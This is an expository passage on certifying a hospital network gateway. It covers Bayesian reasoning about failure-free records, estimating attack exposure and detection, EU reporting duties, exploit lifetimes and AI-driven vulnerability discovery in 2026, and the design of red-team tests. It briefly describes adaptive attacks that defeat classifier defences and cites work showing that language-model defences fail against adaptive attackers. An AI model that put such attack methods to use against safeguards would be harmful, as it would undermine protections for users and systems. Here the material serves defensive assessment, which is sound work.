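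An attacker who relies on luck can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a try, which 300 clean trials cannot rule out, 100 tries give the attacker a 63% chance of getting in. Running 30,000 clean trials lowers the bound to 0.01%, but at that rate a program that makes 10,000 tries again has a 63% chance. A limit on the number of tries, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords, protects the gateway here, but the rule of three does not account for such a limit.

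A developer might apply the rule to the hospitals themselves. With 2,000 hospital-years and no reported breach, the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per hospital per year. That is 0.6 reported breaches a year across all 400 hospitals. The certifier has to divide this by the detection probability to get a bound on actual breaches, which is 1.2 a year if hospitals notice half of all intrusions and 60 a year if they notice one in a hundred.

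### How little failure-free running proves

Reliability engineers faced this problem earlier, with accidents instead of attacks. Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and engineers had to ask whether any amount of testing could show that a flight-control program met that target.

Littlewood and Strigini assumed that a program fails at random at a constant but unknown rate. To represent near-ignorance of that rate, they treated all values as equally plausible. If the program has run for a period t₀ without failing, its chance of surviving a further period t is then t₀/(t₀ + t). However long it has run without failing, it therefore has only a 50% chance of doing so for as long again. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an engineer with no other evidence would first have to observe a billion such hours, which is about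 114,000 years.

By this calculation, the gateway has an even chance of going another five years without a reported breach, and a 5/6 (83%) chance of getting through the certificate's twelve months without one. This is much less comforting than the 0.7% in the table because the two calculations rest on different assumptions. The well-monitored gateway's figures imply that any flaw produces one report a year. Littlewood and Strigini allowed for flaws that produce reports far less often, and such a flaw can easily go unreported for five years.

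They also checked whether a stronger starting belief would help. Suppose an engineer has tested a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. In one of their examples that justifies this conclusion, the engineer had to believe before testing that the chance was 46%, so the thousand hours added only four percentage points. A certifier who feels very confident after a short quiet period was probably very confident before it began.

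Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached similar conclusions at NASA. They calculated that for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Repairing bugs as they appear does not make the method practical, because the easy ones appear first. Extending the trend from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding the 23rd bug alone in one of its programs would take 340,000 years.

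Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and it seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive at random. An attacker chooses the inputs, so a fault that is rare in ordinary use becomes much more worrying. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault has a 67% chance of staying hidden through the gateway's 2,000 hospital-years, but someone who finds it by reading the code can trigger it the same day.

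Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation than before, but engineers then have to trust the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the oracle (which judges whether each result is correct). Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

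### From accidents to attackers

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to apply this theory to security. They reasoned that a system nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach, so they proposed measuring attackers' effort instead of hours of running. Effort includes money, skill and any study the attacker does away from the target. In the simplest version, the chance of no breach is exp(−λ × total effort), where λ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort. The silence formula has the same form, with a × t standing for the effort and d added because, as they noted, the owner may not see every breach.

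Littlewood and colleagues were unsure that the simple version of the calculation was right, because it treats a thousand weak attacks as equal to one strong attack of the same total effort. An attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so success should become less likely as those ideas run out. But attackers also learn about a system from their own failures and from each other's, which makes success more likely. The two effects might cancel out, and Littlewood and colleagues left that question to experiments.

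The table is least reliable when attackers copy each other. The often-attacked gateway faced 100 serious attempts in five years, and the formula treats them as 100 separate tests. Suppose all 100 attackers used the same published method, which has a one-in-ten chance of working against whatever flaw exists. Then the attempts either all succeed or all fail, so they count as only one test. The chance of silence with a flaw present rises from 0.7% to 90%, and the chance of a flaw after silence goes from 0.7% back up to 47%. When a developer reports thousands of blocked attacks, the certifier should ask how many different methods the attackers used.

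### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so many numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer, and the assessor then decides whether even that answer is acceptable.

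*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the least favourable answer for a range of cases, including a record with no failures. Suppose the gateway's certifier will say only that there is a 50% chance of no flaw, and won't estimate how often a flaw would lead to a reported breach. A flaw that caused frequent reports would almost certainly have shown itself by now, and one that caused a report every thousand years poses little danger next year. The worst case is a flaw that causes about one report every four years. Even on that assumption, the chance of a reported breach in the next twelve months is only 4.9%.

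This result is useful because it holds for any a and s, provided that next year's attackers behave like those of the past five years. It still depends on the prior, and if the certifier sees only a 10% chance that the system has no flaw, the worst case rises to 18%.

It also covers only breaches that someone reports, and a cautious prior cannot make up for poor detection. If the certifier also counts unnoticed breaches and keeps the silence formula's other assumptions, the worst case is 9% when hospitals notice half of all breaches and 44% when they notice one in a hundred.

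Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so the certifier has to repeat the search whenever the claim changes. This conservative method can still be too optimistic if its other assumptions are wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear plant's protection system and found that treating tests as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Their method lets the assessor quantify doubt about independence and include it in the calculation. A certifier who suspects that the gateway's attackers copied one another could do the same.

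The gateway's older records can also be weaker evidence, because its early years may have been easier than the coming one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new operating area and completes 200 driving scenarios there without failure. If the assessor ignores its earlier driving, confidence that the vehicle meets its reliability target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this only to 89.9%, and further ones add almost nothing, because the limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs and the reliability targets.

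One way to work within these limits is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new airliner, which might make about a thousand test flights before certification, while a successful type may make a hundred million flights or more over its life. No regulator could get enough evidence to cover that lifetime. But only a few aircraft fly in the first six months, and a thousand clean flights, together with good reasons to think the software has no faults, may be enough evidence for that period. Six months of safe flying then support a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that applies the same idea to self-driving cars, with conservative bounds that tighten as safe driving accumulates.

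The gateway's twelve-month certificate follows similar reasoning, but wider use may make attacks more likely, which is not true of bad weather. Attackers may ignore a gateway installed in ten hospitals but target it once it is in 400. In that case, the certifier can infer little about the later years from a lack of observed attacks in the early ones.

### When a, s and d are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows a, s or d. Strevens states it most carefully, using the example of a search for fossils. If a species existed, the chance of finding a fossil of it depends on how the animals lived, whether any of their remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Experts will estimate each of these differently, so they will agree that finding nothing counts against the species having existed, but not on how much. Strevens thinks agreement on the direction alone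 is worthless, because it leaves open whether the species never existed or the search was too short. This problem doesn't arise when a fossil is found or a breach is confirmed.

On this reading, the T-shirt slogan is about scientific evidence, the kind whose strength people can agree on. Strevens offers this interpretation without defending it. He concedes that its consequence is rather extreme, since no amount of fruitless searching, short of looking everywhere, would count as scientific evidence that something does not exist.

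The objection is serious for the gateway. If the chance of success per attempt is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the chance that the well-monitored gateway has a flaw despite its quiet record rises from 0.7% to 38%. The chance of success per attempt is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it is the chance of exploiting a flaw that nobody has found.

Using a middle value for s understates the risk. Suppose the certifier thinks s is equally likely to be 0.1, for a flaw that is easy to find, or 0.001, for an obscure one. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives a 7% chance of a flaw. The correct method is to calculate the chance of silence for each value and put the average of those chances into the formula, which gives 32%. An easy flaw would probably have produced a report within five years, so most of the remaining risk comes from obscure ones. A certifier who is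 unsure of the inputs should therefore treat silence as weaker evidence than a single best guess would suggest.

People who disagree about the inputs can still sometimes agree on the verdict. With a 50% prior, getting the chance of a flaw below 5% requires a record in which a flaw would have produced at least 2.94 expected reports. Even if every attempt on a flawed gateway succeeded and hospitals noticed every success, a flaw in the rarely attacked gateway would have produced only one expected report in five years. The chance of a flaw after no reports would still be 27%, so this record cannot support the certificate, whatever the values of s and d.

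The poorly monitored gateway has much the same problem. If s is 0.1, it would have to face nearly 600 serious attempts a year, all different, before a quiet record could bring the chance of a flaw below 5%.

Bounds can also support the developer's case. If everyone accepts that the gateway faces at least 20 distinct serious attempts a year, that at least one in ten would succeed against a flaw, and that hospitals notice at least 30% of successes, the chance of a flaw is below 5% whatever the exact values. But it is usually harder to show that a quiet record is strong than to show that it is worthless. The developer needs a lower bound on all three numbers, including s, whereas a low enough upper bound on a alone was enough to reject the rarely attacked gateway's record.

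The plausible range will often cross the threshold. If s is still 0.1, and the certifier knows only that there were between 2 and 20 serious attempts a year and that hospitals noticed between 10% and 50% of successful ones, the chance of a flaw is between 0.7% and 47.5%. Waiting for a sixth quiet year would only lower the upper figure to 47.0%. The certifier would do better to narrow the range by checking attack traffic and past incidents, or to improve the monitoring. If the detection probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, one more quiet year provides as much evidence as fifty would have at the old detection probability.

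## Checking incident data: was the system attacked, and would anyone have noticed?

The gateway's developer will probably summarize its five years in hospitals as "no known incidents". Nobody records the gateway's exposure or the detection probability, but the certifier can gather evidence on both.

### Estimating exposure

The certifier can start by counting the gateways an outsider could reach, using a program that scans public internet addresses and identifies which ones respond as this product. Suppose 310 of the 400 gateways respond, and the other 90 have always been behind another company's firewall. Outsiders have had little chance to attack those 90, so the relevant record shrinks from 2,000 hospital-years to 1,550.

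The next step is to ask what an attacker would gain. Hospitals are attractive to criminals who demand ransoms because they hold sensitive records and cannot work normally without them. But even a valuable target may not have been attacked by anyone with the right skills. The national cybersecurity authority may know of groups that target hospital gateways, and some security companies watch the forums where criminals buy and sell exploits. If someone there has offered money for a way into this product, at least one attacker is interested.

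Attacks on similar products also help in judging whether the gateway was attacked. Rapid7's *The 2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024), a security company's review of 14 months of attacks, found that 36% of the widely exploited vulnerabilities it tracked involved network devices, the category the gateway belongs to. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that attackers ignore such products. But the comparison is loose, because an attacker may prefer a brand with 40,000 customers to one with 400.

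A more direct method is to set up honeypots, which are decoy systems with no real users. Suppose the certifier runs 20 decoy gateways under invented hospital names for three months, and they record 60,000 connections. Almost all will come from programs that try common passwords, or exploits for other companies' products, on every address they find. These connections are weak evidence of whether the gateway could resist the attacker in the claim.

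Suppose fourteen sessions remain in which someone sent messages that only a person who had studied this gateway would send, and that these sessions used only two methods. An attack and its copies count as one test, so the decoys have recorded two distinct serious attempts in three months, a rate of eight a year. Because two is a very small count, the usual 95% interval for the yearly rate is wide, running from about one attempt to 29.

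Decoys also miss some of the most dangerous attackers, such as those who target a specific hospital, notice that no staff log in to the decoy, or study a second-hand gateway at home. And decoys set up now measure attackers' interest this year, while the developer's claim covers the past five years.

The certifier needs old logs to check the earlier years. Many organisations delete theirs after a few months, and a hospital that keeps 90 days of logs can check only about 5% of the five-year record. The developer's crash reports may go back further. A failed exploit often crashes the program it was meant to take over, so a cluster of unexplained crashes in the login software may have come from an attack that nearly worked.

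### Estimating detection

The certifier hears of a breach only if the attack leaves a trace, someone notices it, an investigator works out that the intruder came through the gateway, and the hospital reports it. If the chance of a trace is 80% and each later step has a 50% chance, the chance that the certifier hears of a breach is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Even if the hospitals noticed every trace, it would rise only to 20%.

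A laboratory can test whether an attack would leave traces by deliberately weakening the login software on a test unit, breaking in and reading the log. If the software writes a log entry only after checking a password, an attacker who skips the check leaves no entry. Five years of clean gateway logs would then be no evidence against such an attack, and a hospital could have caught it only with other equipment, such as a monitor that flags large amounts of data leaving the network.

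Staged intrusions test the later steps. The certifier picks 30 hospitals at random and gets permission from their management without warning the security staff. A team then enters through a prepared opening, copies some invented patient records and waits a month. If six hospitals notice the intrusion, trace it to the gateway and start to report it, the estimated chance that a hospital would do all three is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. The selection has to be random because hospitals that volunteer are likely to have good monitoring. The team should also vary how quietly it works, since results from a clumsy intrusion will overestimate how well hospitals would handle a careful one.

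This measures detection today. If most hospitals bought their monitoring systems last year, the figure for the first four years should be much lower.

Incident-response companies publish median figures for dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. In recent years these medians have been roughly ten days to two weeks. They cover only intrusions that somebody found, and in many of those the attackers revealed themselves with a ransom demand. A spy who copied records for five years and was never discovered would not be counted, so the short medians don't show that an intrusion from the gateway's early years would have been found by now.

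### Who has to report what

The gateway's developer has been legally required to report some attacks since 11 September 2026, when the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, took effect (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The act will not apply in full until December 2027 (Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026).

Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability in a product they sell in the EU, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for a vulnerability,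 or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

According to ENISA, these reports go to authorities, although Brombach describes them as public. The manufacturer files with a national incident response team, which passes the notification to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives it at the same time, and market surveillance authorities get some of the information. A certifying body that is not among these recipients may see none of it, so it should ask the manufacturer for copies of all its filings.

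The new reporting duty provides only limited evidence about the gateway's past, because it has covered less than three months of the five years. It also applies only once the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, and the act's definition of active exploitation requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor abused the flaw. A manufacturer that never investigates its crash reports will therefore have little to report.

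The reporting system also misses most failed attacks. According to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), voluntary reports of near misses will come in a later phase. For now, the filings can reveal successful attacks but don't reliably show exposure to attack. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, such as telling data-protection authorities about breaches of patient data, but a hospital can report a breach without knowing that the intruder came through the gateway.

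### Why databases mislead

The number of breaches or flaws that public databases list for a product depends partly on how closely the product is monitored, so a developer that cites a lower count than a rival's may not have the more secure product. Suppose customers of a closely monitored product suffer ten breaches and report eight, while customers of a poorly monitored product suffer forty and report four. A buyer who compares only the reports will choose the second product, even though it had four times as many breaches.

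Vulnerability counts have a similar problem because researchers spend more time on popular products. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues collected 233 vulnerabilities from three databases and found that 97 were in Microsoft products. They suggest that well-known vendors might account for a large share because they have many products and users and track flaws carefully. If a vulnerability database has no entries for a gateway used in 400 hospitals, the most likely reason is that few researchers have examined it. Bug bounty reports have the same bias, since researchers choose where to look.

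Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits, fines and bad press, so the certifier will learn more by asking every hospital in confidence. A hospital that never found out how its intruder got in may answer no to "Has anyone breached your gateway?", so it is better to ask about any intrusion whose entry point remains unknown. If eleven hospitals each had one such intrusion, the gateway may have been breached as many as eleven times, and the developer's statement would still be true.

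New reporting laws distort comparisons over time. If EU figures for exploited vulnerabilities jump after September 2026, some of the increase will come from the new duty to report them.

### How long an exploit can stay secret

The best-known evidence on secret exploits is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the US research organisation RAND. It draws on the records of a private group that found and kept exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that nobody has released a fix for. The records cover more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public.

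Because so many of the exploits were still secret, Ablon and Bogart could not just average the completed lifetimes. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate life expectancy while some patients are still alive. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure of the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. If lifetimes follow an exponential curve with that average, an exploit has a 48% chance of staying secret for five years, the length of the gateway's record.

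Outsiders rarely found the same flaws. In a typical year, they discovered and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stockpile. Over the whole 14 years the figure was 40%, according to Ablon's conference slides, which share the report's title. She offers two explanations, and the data cannot show which is right. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. A certifier would much prefer the second, because if flaws are plentiful, a determined attacker will probably find one.

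Once the group had found an exploitable flaw, it needed a median of only 22 days to build a working exploit.

Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured how often flaws became public, but the greater worry is how often a hostile group finds them and keeps them secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown disputed the study's lifetimes. In his experience, exploits lasted closer to one year on average and three years at most. By those figures, no exploit would have lasted through the whole period of the gateway's record.

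RAND's figure deserves more weight because it comes from dated records, although Brown may be right that patching had sped up. Both figures may understate the danger for the gateway. Nearly half of RAND's exploits were for Microsoft products or Linux, which many researchers examine. A flaw in a little-studied hospital product could easily stay secret for longer.

Tierney and colleagues provide a newer estimate, from data up to August 2022. For business infrastructure software, they found an average of 1,115 days, or about three years, from the last major release before someone discovered a flaw to the release of its fix. They included only flaws that had a fix, so flaws that were still secret could not raise the average. Because of how they measured the interval and which flaws they included, the estimate does not mean that secret exploits now last half as long.

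### The flaws that came to light in 2026

In 2026 AI tools began to uncover large numbers of old flaws, including in products that had run for years without trouble. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned organisations in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) to expect a wave of fixes for "decades of technical debt".

On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual review, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous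 month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The British government had also used AI to check its own networks in a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS. When it extended the project to live systems, the AI found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical.

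Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC changed its account and said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Both statements may be accurate, because attacks can rise markedly and still lag far behind the number of newly found flaws. But the increase had begun before officials announced it. Anyone who took "no rise observed" in September to mean "no rise" may already have been wrong, and would have been wrong within weeks.

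The number of Linux fixes is the most uncomfortable figure for a certifier, because one month's work turned up more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a kernel that runs on an enormous number of machines and whose code anyone can read. Horne's figure does not show how many of them were old, or how many an attacker could have used in practice, so a certifier cannot derive a prior for the gateway from it. It does lend some support to the higher priors that Böhme's argument suggested, especially for a gateway that few people have studied.

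The lack of matching exploitation also fits the second explanation of a quiet record, that few people tried, because attackers had easier ways in. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn's attacks were new, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Many of the newly found flaws may have been harmless for years only because attackers didn't need them.

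That protection weakens as searching takes less work. Dave Chismon of the NCSC points out that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, so the job is well suited to automation. Suppose an AI tool cuts the gateway expert's two months of work to a week. Her attack then scores 7 points instead of 13, and a flaw that would not have stopped the gateway from passing at AVA_VAN.2 now makes it fail at every level. The NCSC wrote about the subject again on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved a difficult test called Zero Energy.

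The NCSC described the tools behind the new attacks as exhaustive but noisy, and so easy to detect, though it warned that later ones may be stealthier. If a well-monitored hospital recorded many such attacks in autumn 2026 and none succeeded, those few months may be better evidence of security than the quiet years before them, at least against the familiar methods these tools use.

### Accepting, discounting or rejecting "no known incidents"

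The certifier can now apply the silence formula to the gateway's estimates. With eight serious attempts a year, a 20% detection probability and the earlier one-in-ten chance of success, a flaw would have led to only 0.8 reports on average in five years. The quiet record therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 31%. Given the intervals from the decoys and the staged intrusions, that chance could be anywhere from below 1% to 49%, so the certifier should give the record some weight but not base the certificate on it.

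Accepting a developer's statement means treating it as strong evidence, which requires about three expected reports even on cautious estimates. If the statement is rejected, the record gets no weight, but this does not count against the product. Because the inputs are multiplied together, one answer in the last column below is normally enough to reject the statement, however good the other answers are.

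| What to check | Accept | Discount | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The certified version and settings ran throughout | Some parts changed, so count only the time since | The developer cannot say what customers were running |
| Serious attempts | Decoys and logs show many distinct methods | Most attacks copied a few methods | Nothing suggests that the attacker in the claim ever tried |
| Traces | A break-in leaves a log entry, and customers keep their logs for years | Customers delete their logs after a few months | A break-in leaves no trace that customers could see |
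| Staged intrusions | Most randomly chosen sites notice and report them | Some sites do | No site does |
| Customers | The certifier asked all of them in confidence, including about unexplained intrusions | Only some replied | Nobody asked, and the developer waited for complaints |
| Developer | It investigates crashes and shares its legal notifications | It investigates only when a customer complains | It has no way to receive or follow up reports |
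| Coming year | Attackers and their tools will be much the same | Wider use or cheaper tools make attacks more likely | Someone has published a working attack that the developer has not fixed |

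## Commissioning a red team and interpreting a null result

The absence of observed attacks on the gateway is too weak to support a certificate, so the certifier needs to commission a red team, a group of people or programs that attacks the product. If the team gets in with an attack that scores 13 points or fewer, the claim is false and the developer has a flaw to repair. If the team finds no way in, it reports a null result, and the certifier has to decide how strongly that result supports the claim.

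A system can go years without a successful attack and still have serious weaknesses, as tests at American airports showed. By 2015, no one had destroyed an aircraft with a bomb carried through a U.S. passenger checkpoint for more than ten years. In June of that year, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The official results are classified, so the figure comes from officials who had been briefed on them. One tester set off the metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency after the report.

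Screeners caught about 4% of the items the testers carried, if that figure is right. An airport can't calculate this rate from its own records, which list only what screeners found. The testers could count the misses because they knew what they were carrying.

Officials disagreed about what kind of attacker such testers represented. John Pistole, then head of the screening agency, told Congress in 2013 that they were like "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly. John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the 2015 tests, testified that his testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. That made the failures much more serious than failures against unusually well-informed attackers, because they showed that people without special knowledge could get past screening.

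Red teams find similar gaps in computer networks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported on two tests by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its testers gained control of the central account system at both organisations, but only one security team detected and contained the initial break-in. The other could have truthfully reported that it had observed no attack, even though its network had been compromised.

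### The attacker, the inside knowledge and the budget

The first choice is which attacker the team should imitate. The gateway's claim covers an expert with two months or a proficient attacker with three, so the team needs at least that much skill and time. Hiring a stronger team than the claim requires is better, because the laboratory can score a successful attack and may find that it lies above the limit, but scoring cannot show what a better team would have done after a weak one fails.

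A certifier gains little by hiring a red team that is only as good as a typical serious attacker. In the earlier calculations, each serious attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success against a flawed gateway. At that rate, a null result from one attempt lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47%. The certifier needs a team that is much more likely to find a flaw if one exists.

Giving the team inside knowledge is the cheapest way to improve that chance. The developer can provide the source code, the design documents, a few test units and an engineer who answers questions. The gateway's attacker can buy a second-hand unit and take the software apart, which answers the objection developers sometimes raise that a real attacker starts with nothing. It also makes little sense to pay experts for weeks of work that the developer could save them in an afternoon. If the team finds a way in,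 the laboratory adds back the time and knowledge an outsider would have needed. Even if that puts the attack above 13 points, the certifier should want to know about it.

The certifier should also decide where the attack starts. A test from the internet shows whether an outsider can get past the login page. A test from inside the hospital's network shows what an attacker can do after stealing a login or finding another way in. The two tests need separate results, because if the red team can't get past the login page, everything behind it remains untested.

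The budget should cover both hours and calendar time. Four people working for two weeks put in about as many hours as one person working for two months, but they may never reach an idea that takes three weeks of background reading. The contract should also reserve time for each part of the product. Otherwise the team may spend all its time on the administration page, which is old-fashioned and fun to attack, and report "no findings" for an update mechanism it never examined.

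### Independence from the developer

The developer usually pays for the red team and would usually like a null result. The certifier can limit the resulting bias by choosing the team, fixing its fee in advance and receiving its report directly. The developer still has to provide documents and test units, but should not be able to shorten the test or edit the findings.

The people who defend the system also shouldn't know the red team's plan. In 2003 guards at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, repelled four simulated terrorist attacks in one exercise. The Energy Department's inspector general reported the following January that two of the guards had been allowed to see computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. The exercise therefore showed little about how the guards would handle a surprise attack.

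A developer can also present a misleading null result by reporting selectively, even if every team it hires is honest. Suppose the gateway has a flaw that any one team would find 60% of the time. If the developer privately hires three teams whose results are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds nothing is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The developer can then show the certifier that team's report and withhold the others. The remedy is to require the developer to list every security test of the product, including those it stopped early, and sign a statement that the list is complete.

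### Freedom to adapt

An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and changes method to suit it, as Hobbs did with the false notches in the Bramah lock. A team that runs only standard tools will report success against old-fashioned defences and failure against unfamiliar ones, even if those are weak.

The best-documented case comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, then makes that change, recalculates and repeats. In 2017 several groups of researchers proposed defences, tried such attacks on them and reported that the attacks mostly failed.

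Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some put a step such as rounding in front of the classifier. Rounding has no useful gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Others altered each picture at random, so the gradient pointed somewhere different every time. The classifiers still made the same kinds of mistakes, but the usual attack could no longer find them.

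The three researchers changed the attack to suit each defence. Against a rounding step, they ran the picture through the real defence but calculated the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth step. Against random alterations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, and accuracy on attacked pictures fell to zero for several. The two remaining defences didn't hide the gradient. One of these, a classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked pictures, still labelled 47% of the researchers' attacked pictures correctly, about what its developers had reported.

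The 2018 paper also lists signs that an attack failed because of its own flaws. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since he can replace a cat with a dog. If he still fails, something is wrong with the attack, and its failure under stricter limits is no evidence for the defence. A gateway team can run a similar check by switching off a protection and trying its tools on what is left. If the tools fail there too, their failure against the full system is very little evidence that the protection works.

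In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models and found that most failed once attackers adapted to them.

A red team needs time and permission to adapt. The team testing the gateway should be allowed to write its own tools, combine small flaws, attack the third-party software and try again after a first attempt fails. Rules that protect hospitals, such as a ban on touching live patient data, are reasonable, though using a test unit removes the need for most of them. The final report should list all other restrictions, because real attackers won't follow them.

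### When to stop, and what to disclose

The certifier should write the stopping rule before the test begins, because a developer who can end the test at any time will be tempted to end it when the team is finding nothing. The simplest rule is a fixed amount of work, extended if the team has a promising lead when its time runs out. Without the extension, a test could end two days before the team finishes an exploit, and that would not be a useful null result.

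Stopping at the first successful attack is also a mistake, because the developer will repair that flaw and ask for the certificate when the team may have tested only a tenth of the product. The team should record the flaw, continue testing for the full period, and then check the repair, since repairs often introduce new flaws.

When testers find no exploitable vulnerabilities, the certifier needs much more than a sentence saying so. The report should give the version and settings of the system tested, the testers' skills, the hours they spent, the dates of the test, and what the developer gave them and refused them. It should describe the methods they tried on each part, the parts they skipped and the leads they dropped. If AI models did some of the work, the report should name the models and give the number of attempts and the spending limit for each. A later reader can then see whether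 a new method or a stronger model has made the test out of date.

Even with a report this complete, the certifier can't tell how likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed. The certifier has to test the team to estimate that.

### Positive controls

In security testing, a positive control is a flaw planted on purpose to learn whether a test would find one. Medical laboratories use the same method. When they check blood for a virus, they also run a sample known to contain it, and if that sample comes back negative, the other negative results can't be trusted.

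Suppose the certifier has someone plant ten flaws in a test copy of the gateway, and the red team finds six. Its estimated miss rate is then 40%. If the team finds no unplanted flaws, that null result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, which lowers a 50% chance that one exists to 29%.

Ten planted flaws are a small sample, so the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 26% to 88%. The chance of a flaw after the null result could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 11%. Even a team that finds all ten could have a miss rate as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the team would have to find 59 planted flaws out of 59. Hardly any certifier could afford to have that many realistic flaws made.

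The bigger problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The person who plants them can only use ideas he has already had, and the team has probably had the same ideas. Any real flaws that remain after five years in hospitals are ones that previous searches missed. If the team would find only 30% of flaws like those, its null result lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 41%. The certifier should treat the score on planted flaws as an optimistic estimate, unless there is reason to think they were unusually well hidden.

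The product's own history is a good source of realistic flaws. The developer can put back vulnerabilities that it repaired in earlier versions, including some that took years to find. An engineer can also often copy the mistakes behind flaws that researchers have published in rival gateways. The flaws should vary in difficulty and cover each part of the product, so that the results show where the team is weak. If a team finds all five flaws in the web pages but only one of five in the update mechanism, its null result is useful to the certifier only for the web pages.

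The red team shouldn't know how many flaws were planted in the test copy, or it will stop when it has found them all. It also shouldn't be able to compare the test copy with the version on sale, since the differences would reveal the planted flaws. Someone has to keep a list of these flaws and destroy the test copy afterwards, so that none of them ends up in a hospital's system, where it could expose patient records.

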